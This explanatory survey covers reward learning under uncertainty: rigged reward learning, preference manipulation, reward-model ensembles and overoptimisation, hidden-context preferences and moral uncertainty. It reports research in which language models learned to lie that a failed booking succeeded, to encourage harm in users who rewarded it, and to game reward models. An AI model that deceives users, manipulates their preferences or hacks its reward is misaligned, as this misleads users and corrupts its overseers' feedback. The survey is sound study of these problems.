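Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process still has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards, if the set of environments is large enough. In this example, they assign the reward $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the world where both parents say "banker", where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor rewards. Worlds where the parents disagree get an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree,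 so the rewards of those two worlds average to $R_B$. The general proof builds such assignments one step at a time.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive counterpart, in which a ghost has already chosen the career and will possess whichever parent the agent asks. Each answer is as likely as before, but the ghost's choice now determines what either parent would say. In the original version, finding the mother's diary would change what the agent expects from her but not from the father, which gives it a reason to choose between them. Finding the ghost's diary in the new version would change what it expects from both.

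An unriggable process can still lead to absurd behaviour. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The uninfluenceable counterpart has the same expected rewards and therefore the same best policy, so making the process uninfluenceable doesn't fix the problem. The designer also has to choose the right fact for the agent to learn.

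### A choice that is worse under every candidate

Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept less reward under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and colleagues show this by adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function is correct. The scores below use the earlier values of 10 and 2.

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Score under the reward it will adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
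| Ask the mother ("banker") | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Ask the father ("doctor") | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the agent asks the mother because it compares 9 with 2. An agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces such a choice.

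They propose a counterfactual repair. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour can write one itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, anything it writes itself is no evidence of what that reward would have been. The repair is to pick a default policy and treat whatever the agent would have learned by following it as the true reward.

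The test used a small grid world where money is worth 10 under the banker reward, a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each step subtracts 0.1. One agent adopted the first answer it heard. The counterfactual agent's default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defined the true reward.

| What the parents will say | Adopts the first answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
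| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to ask a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because it gives the banker reward half the weight until it asks. The third result is weaker evidence, because it depends on counting the mother's answer as correct. The ordinary agent asks the father only because he is nearer, and this choice would look better if his answer counted equally.

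The repair also has a serious drawback: designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) raises a similar objection to the known remedies for feedback tampering, where an agent manipulates people into giving it better feedback. Some remedies need full Bayesian or counterfactual reasoning, which is hard to implement, and others limit the user's ability to correct a bad reward. Designers therefore have to trade off protection from manipulation against the openness to correction that made uncertain agents attractive.

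### When people's preferences change

Uninfluenceable learning needs a fixed fact to learn about, but people's preferences change, and an AI system can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward MDP in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The reward parameter $\theta$ represents the person's current state of mind and changes along with the state $s$ according to $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$. The same event can receive different rewards before and after $\theta$ changes, so the designer has to decide which $\theta$ to use to evaluate it.

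In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none works in every case. The table lists six of the eight.

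| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays off after a few steps |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays off immediately |
| The person at the start | Prevents people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out aiming for improvements on that path |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | Rewards clickbait, which works at once and costs trust later |
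| Every version of the person: all must prefer the policy to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They compare recommender systems trained on clicks to the first row, and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it, to the second. Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but can create others, as with clickbait.

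The third row is the closest to uninfluenceable learning, since the system can't alter what the person wanted at the start. That fixed target removes the motive to tamper with the evidence, but changing the person may still be the best way to reach it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now scores every day at −10.

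Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes, so more data about Bob or Derek wouldn't settle which version of them should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at why a preference changed. If someone's later choices reflect more careful thought, an assistant should follow those choices, but if the person has stopped considering all the information, it might keep to the earlier ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from the path they would follow under a baseline policy. Nobody would have to decide which changes are legitimate, but the limits would restrict good teaching as much as manipulation.

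### Language models that shift feedback and preferences

Language models can already learn to manipulate the feedback that trains them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it, even when they made up just 2% of the total. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were language models with vulnerabilities that the researchers wrote in, so the results don't show how often real users would reward manipulation.

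Usage data suggest that some would. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. A model trained on those ratings would be rewarded for producing more such conversations.

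A model can also steer its own training without planning to. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Raters chose those answers for their quality, but a comparison records only which answer won, not why, so the learned reward favoured the word as well. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%. The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and the word, but the process was still riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the learned reward depended on the policy that generated the answers.

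Changing what people want may be harder than changing their feedback. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The subject never came up for 40% of those assigned to the covert chatbot. The chatbot also followed a fixed instruction and didn't learn from its results, so the experiment doesn't measure what a system trained to change minds could achieve.

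Preferences can also shift when nobody intends it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 people advise strangers on real dilemmas. Compared with reading a fixed AI-written text, a short chat with a model told not to recommend anything moved participants' priorities 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards personal interests. The effect had almost vanished by the next task.

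In a longer trial, people came to want the assistant itself more. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people randomly assigned to personal topics, but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal ones.

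These are stated preferences, and they may have changed because participants discovered that the AI was more supportive than they expected, as people did in the researchers' five-minute experiments. If so, the change is a legitimate response to new information. But a system trained to maximise use would be rewarded for the change even if people later regretted it.

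## Ensembles of reward models in language model training

A language model in training produces far more answers than people could rate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Like any proxy reward, the reward model has errors, and they do more damage the harder the language model optimises for its scores.

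The judgements are usually comparisons. A person reads a prompt $x$ with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. The standard observation model, called Bradley–Terry, is Boltzmann rationality with two options:

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An answer that scores 1 point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change them.

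### Why hard optimisation makes answers worse

There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

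KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This is over-optimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling follows

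$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

which peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

Selection explains part of this. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, the top-scoring answer owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can shrink the gains but can't make true quality fall. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for instance if they grow larger on the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

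Training strongly amplifies such errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to the penalised problem above, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the error raises that answer's odds against a correctly scored one by a factor of $e^{1/\eta}$, which is 2.7 when $\eta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\eta = 0.1$.

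More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best possible gain by only about 41%. Allowing a KL divergence much above $\log M$ adds nothing and risks over-optimisation.

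### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble of reward models can, in principle, show which scores are unreliable, which a single model cannot do. The developer trains several reward models with different random seeds or different samples of the data, treats each one as a candidate reward, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The developer doesn't specify a prior, and every member counts equally. The talk *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Gopalan, 2024) described ten reward models that differed only in their random starting points and training runs. They gave noticeably different scores to the same harmless answer about Superman, and such disagreements were common across a large test set.

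Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of an answer:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The last formula subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the three rules can choose three different answers:

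| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus 0.25 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 1 | **6** | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | **4.5** |

Maximising the mean score selects A, although one model scores it very low. Maximising the worst-case score selects B, for the same reason that an inverse-reward-design robot avoids the lava. Maximising the penalised score selects C for any $\lambda$ between 1/12 and 1/2.

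Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

This formula approaches the mean as $\tau$ grows and the worst case as $\tau$ approaches 0. Keeping the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance. With $\tau = 2$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.25$, the full formula gives the answers scores of 3.1, 4.0 and 4.5, so C is again the highest. The three rules therefore differ mainly in how cautious they are.

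Worst-case scoring has the same problem with arbitrary zero points here as in inverse reward design. For example, adding 5 to every score from Model 3 moves B from first place to last. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

### How much ensembles helped

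Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. They trained five small reward models on the choices of a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles scored about 30% higher than a single reward model when the labels were clean and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. The worst-case and penalised rules showed no over-optimisation even at $n = 12{,}500$, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

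Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered final quality. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimised their mean, but by only 20% under the variance penalty. A language model trained on the mean evidently drifts towards answers that some of the reward models score too highly.

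All five of those reward models started from the same pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this made them too similar. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained each one five times on the comparisons. That gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 scored almost the same on ordinary test data. For summaries of online posts, the largest models agreed with people 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models pretrained with different seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

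With best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the unoptimised language model's 85.3% of the time. Ensembles of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models shared pretraining and to 90% when their pretraining differed. Averaging the ensemble's rewards usually worked as well as more cautious rules, and taking the lowest reward worked less well overall. The judge in this test was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separately trained language model as the judge, they found more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning.

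These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, and probably closer to real use, because people made the comparisons.

### When every member is wrong in the same direction

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the optimised language models' outputs. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, roughly 50% of its answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false. The ensembles prevented none of this because all their members, including those with different pretraining, scored these features highly.

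Suppose that each reward model's error on list-form answers is the sum of a shared error of +1 and an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of the individual part to 0.22, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.05, but the shared error stays at 1. A variance penalty doesn't help either, because the models disagree about lists no more than about anything else. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the result of optimising its mean approaches the result of optimising the average reward that the training recipe produces, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members. Any bias in that average therefore carries over to the result.

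This is another case of the missing-candidate problem. The candidates share one training recipe, with the same comparisons, kind of network and pretraining text, so they may all err in the same direction. Low disagreement then shows only that the recipe gives consistent results. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation leads. Varying the raters and the pretraining text as well as the seed would probably make the candidates more diverse, but an error that nearly all raters make would remain.

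### Bayesian reward models

Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute. An ensemble can use less by giving one network several output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a test in which a network with three such outputs did about as well as three separate reward models. But the outputs share everything the network has learned about text, so they are more likely than separate models to make the same errors.

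A Bayesian reward model instead has a probability distribution over its own weights, usually estimated with the Laplace approximation. The developer trains the network and then measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The result is a bell-shaped distribution centred on those values and wider in the directions where the fit worsens slowly, because the data leave those directions more uncertain. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), the distribution covers only a small set of extra weights added to a pretrained model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) restricts the distribution to the last layer, about 512 weights, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people next, much as active inverse reward design chooses its questions. *Bayesian Preference Learning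 for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers its distribution from a few examples supplied at the time of use.

These methods take little compute, and they let the agent request information it lacks. But a distribution centred on one trained network covers an even narrower range of reward functions than an ensemble does. If the pretrained network represents a thorough answer and a padded one in the same way, every setting of its last layer will give them the same reward.

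### Disagreement among people is not lack of data

Uncertainty in a reward model can also arise because people want different things. Ensembles and Laplace approximations are designed to measure uncertainty that more data would resolve, but more data won't remove these differences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or instructions.

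In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American grants for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the rest, and leaving them out is worth 0 to everyone. The average value of mentioning them is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should do so. But in 80% of the comparisons, the user prefers the response without the grants, so the reward model learns to score responses that mention them lower.

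Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by how often they win against the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. In the example, more data would make every member of an ensemble more certain of the wrong ranking.

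Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution for each answer. In the simplest version it gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ means that the answer's value depends on something hidden, and it stays large however many comparisons the developer collects.

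The researchers tested this on data from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward models had no information about which criterion each rater had used. The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model and training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
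|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Standard, both | 25% | 68% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32% | 66% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13% | 66% |

The cautious score is the value that an answer has a 99% chance of exceeding. The improvement comes from this caution, since ranking answers by the average of the learned distribution did worse than the standard method. The table covers only reward models, because the researchers did not train chatbots with them.

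Caution works here because the low end of the distribution reflects the raters who were looking for harm, but it would not necessarily help the students. With the numbers above, the worst result is −1 if the chatbot mentions the grants and 0 if it doesn't, so a cautious chatbot leaves them out. If we instead describe silence as a loss of 20 to the students who need the money, the worst result of leaving the grants out becomes −20, and the same chatbot mentions them, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more comparisons can't settle which description is right, so the developer has to decide how to weigh one group against another.

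### Uncertainty penalties in 2026

Some recent work combines both kinds of uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value $\mu$ by a term that grows with the disagreement $\sigma_m$ among five value estimates and the disagreement $\sigma_h$ among three simulated raters:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

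Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights for the two kinds of disagreement. In a grid world with traps that gave a misleading reward, the method cut trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. In a smaller grid, removing $\sigma_h$ raised trap visits from about 0 to 4, and removing $\sigma_m$ raised them to 9. An agent that estimated both but didn't discount its rewards made 13.5 visits, not far below the standard agent's 16.2, so estimating uncertainty helped little without the discount.

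This is weak evidence for language models. Singha tested only grid worlds and simulated walking robots, and programmed one rater to score the traps erratically and another to overrate them consistently. The raters therefore disagreed exactly where the reward was wrong, which was not true of the lists and padded summaries. The agent's true return in the smaller grid was −4.0, better than the standard agent's −19.8 but still negative, although the goal was worth 10. The formula also makes the agent prefer the more uncertain of two equally bad actions when values are negative. An action worth −10 scores −10 with no disagreement, but −2 if disagreement raises the denominator to 5.

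*The Alignment Auditor* infers a posterior over rewards from a language model's answers and uses the uncertainty to test whether a reward is ready for training. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen network, and each of five rounds of data updates the previous round's posterior. In the main test, the model under study had learned to avoid toxic language. A fresh model trained on the average reward after one round avoided toxic words but produced broken, evasive fragments. Training on the rewards from later rounds made it about as non-toxic as a model trained on the original reward, and its answers made sense.

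The posterior's variance also rose with an answer's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles lacked this kind of warning. Much of the correlation follows from the formula, though, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features become more extreme. And as in active inverse reward design, the posterior can narrow even if the true reward is not a weighted sum of those features.

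Recent tests on current methods of training language models have had mixed results. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) modifies GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO treats every score as equally reliable, whereas the modified version gives less weight to scores that the reward model marks as unreliable. On three sets of preference data, this reduced reward hacking and improved the final answers. Developers often train a model on stored data first, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point, and assume that a stronger penalty will make later training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, a stronger penalty instead made reward hacking worse once the model began learning from its own new answers. The penalty doesn't take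 account of disagreement among reward models, so this result isn't direct evidence against ensembles. There is also no standard way to compare the many designs, so *RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a common framework for testing them.

Little is publicly known about whether leading developers use explicit reward uncertainty in the models they release. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who work at Apple, call ensembling a "widely used practice", but they cite research papers and name no released model that depends on it. Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, so large developers have known about the problem and this remedy for years. Their papers report experiments but don't describe how either company trains its products.

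## Moral uncertainty: choosing among theories without a common scale

The candidates so far have been guesses about what a designer, a user or a group of raters wants. But someone can know what everybody wants, and what each act would bring about, and still not know what is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would either save Anne, but at half her healthy level of welfare, or cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits it, both survive at slightly less than half their healthy level.

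Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Her degree of belief in each view is her *credence* in it. The *choiceworthiness* of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to one moral theory, and it plays the part that reward played in earlier sections. If $p_i$ is the credence in theory $T_i$ and $C_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ under that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of $a$ is

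$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i\, C_i(a)$$

| Option | Only human welfare counts (0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan maximises expected choiceworthiness by splitting the vial, even though splitting is slightly wrong under both theories and she is therefore certain that it is not the best option. Either alternative carries an even chance of a serious wrong, and MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless to take that chance.

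MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule mainly on the grounds that people already treat other kinds of uncertainty this way, and nobody uses a separate decision rule for biology. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if, as a critic might object, moral truths could not have been otherwise. The 1,000th digit of π could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a diner, Sophie, who won't eat a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to go to great lengths to find out which kind she had before she could decide what to order.

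### The missing unit

Susan's two theories measure welfare in the same unit and differ only in whose welfare they count, but most pairs of theories share no unit. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in Theory 1 and 0.1 in Theory 2.

| Option | Theory 1 (0.9) | Theory 2 (0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness | The same, with Theory 2 divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | **0.9** |
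| B | 0 | 100 | **10** | 0.1 |

Dividing Theory 2's numbers by 100 reverses the decision, but the theory still ranks every option in the same order, and a difference that was three times as large as another still is. The numbers form an interval scale, like temperature, which is the same whether it is written in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The decision switches from A to B when the multiplier rises above 0.09, and nothing in Theory 2 determines what the multiplier should be.

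Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* gives an example with two theories that agree that only happiness matters. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion but halve average happiness, which is a great gain if total happiness matters and a loss if average happiness does. If the theories are compared using raw totals and raw averages, a person would need to be more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view before rejecting the policy. Multiplying every average by 6 billion, so that both theories give today's world the same value, lowers the required confidence to two thirds, although the average view itself is unchanged.

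One response is to calibrate theories where they agree. If one theory values welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it is natural to let a unit of welfare count the same under both. But the total and average views agree in too many places for this to give a single answer. They agree about how much better one life is than another in a world of one person, and also in a world of two equally happy people. If their numbers match for one-person worlds, the total view's numbers are twice as large for two-person worlds, so the result depends on which worlds are used to calibrate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, the method is also little help in comparing theories as different as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

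Another response is to infer how much a choice matters under each theory from judgements about what to do when uncertain. If a diner should avoid veal whenever their credence in a strict view of animal ethics exceeds 1%, then the choice matters about 100 times as much under that view as under its rival. Hedden objects that this is circular, because the rule was supposed to produce such judgements. The method could still make a person's judgements consistent, but Hedden reports having few such intuitions to start from.

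Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, replaces each theory's numbers with the person's own. For each theory, the person asks how much they would want each option if that theory were true. The answers are all in the same unit, even for a theory that comes with no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments. As a result, two people with identical moral beliefs may get different recommendations because one of them cares less about morality. Makins accepts this because the proposal is about what is rational for a person who also has other aims.

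### Swamping

Even with a shared scale, a theory with enormous stakes can determine the choice when we have very little credence in it. In the table above, with its original numbers, B wins as long as the credence in Theory 2 is above about 1%. If B were worth a billion under Theory 2, a credence of about one in a billion would be enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but who devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving insect suffering because about $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time.

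Makins points out that swamping comes from the same property that makes the rule attractive. People wear seatbelts because an unlikely crash would be so bad, and Susan splits the vial for a similar reason. One could ignore theories with very small credences, but then the result would depend on how finely one divides the theories, and one could ignore many small risks that add up to a large one. One could instead put a ceiling on choiceworthiness, but near the ceiling a person would refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of success, however many extra lives that would save.

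The most demanding theory does not always determine what the rule recommends. MacAskill and colleagues consider Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to fight poverty. They roughly estimate that a 10% credence in Singer's conclusion is enough to make keeping the money inappropriate, but a credence below 1% may not be.

### Following one theory, or letting them vote

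The simplest way to avoid comparing theories is to act on the one with the highest credence, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates it with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She enjoys pork most and lentils least, and divides her credence among four views.

| Dinner | Only humans' welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates' welfare counts too (30%) | All animals' welfare counts (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
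|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

Her favourite theory permits only the pie, although she is 60% confident that eating it is wrong. The rule's recommendation also depends on how she counts theories. Someone with a 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism would have to act as an egoist if they split utilitarianism into ten versions of 9% each. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who once defended the rule, gave it up in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some alternative under every theory the person takes seriously.

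Kira could instead pick the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. This avoids the counting problem but still doesn't account for how much is at stake. Under this rule, Susan could not split the vial, because splitting is certain to be at least slightly wrong.

Voting rules suit theories that only rank options. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading, Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but the question of how much worse has no meaning within it. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, which ordinary training of reward models also turned out to follow. An option gets one point from each theory for every option that theory ranks below it, and each theory's points are weighted by the credence in that theory.

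If Susan knew only the two rankings, all three of her options would score 1, because the rankings don't show that splitting the vial is nearly the best option under both theories. Adding a slightly slower way of giving the whole vial to Anne would break the tie, even though nobody would choose it, since it is a little worse than the original way under both theories. The original way would then score 2, while splitting the vial and giving it all to Charlotte would each score 1.5. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to how one divides up the options.

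### Giving each theory an equal say

Where theories do have interval scales, one can choose the units so that every theory has the same spread. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, meaning the gap between the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the variance. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of theory $i$'s values, each option's new value is

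$$\frac{C_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Multiplying a theory's numbers by 100 now has no effect, because $\sigma_i$ grows by the same factor. With $\sigma_i$ calculated over Susan's three options, splitting the vial averages 0.67 and the alternatives about −0.34 and −0.33, so she still splits it. When there are only two options, the method always favours the option with more credence behind it, so A beats B in the earlier table.

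The drawback appears when the set of options changes. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count morally receives four proposals.

| Proposal | All sentient animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
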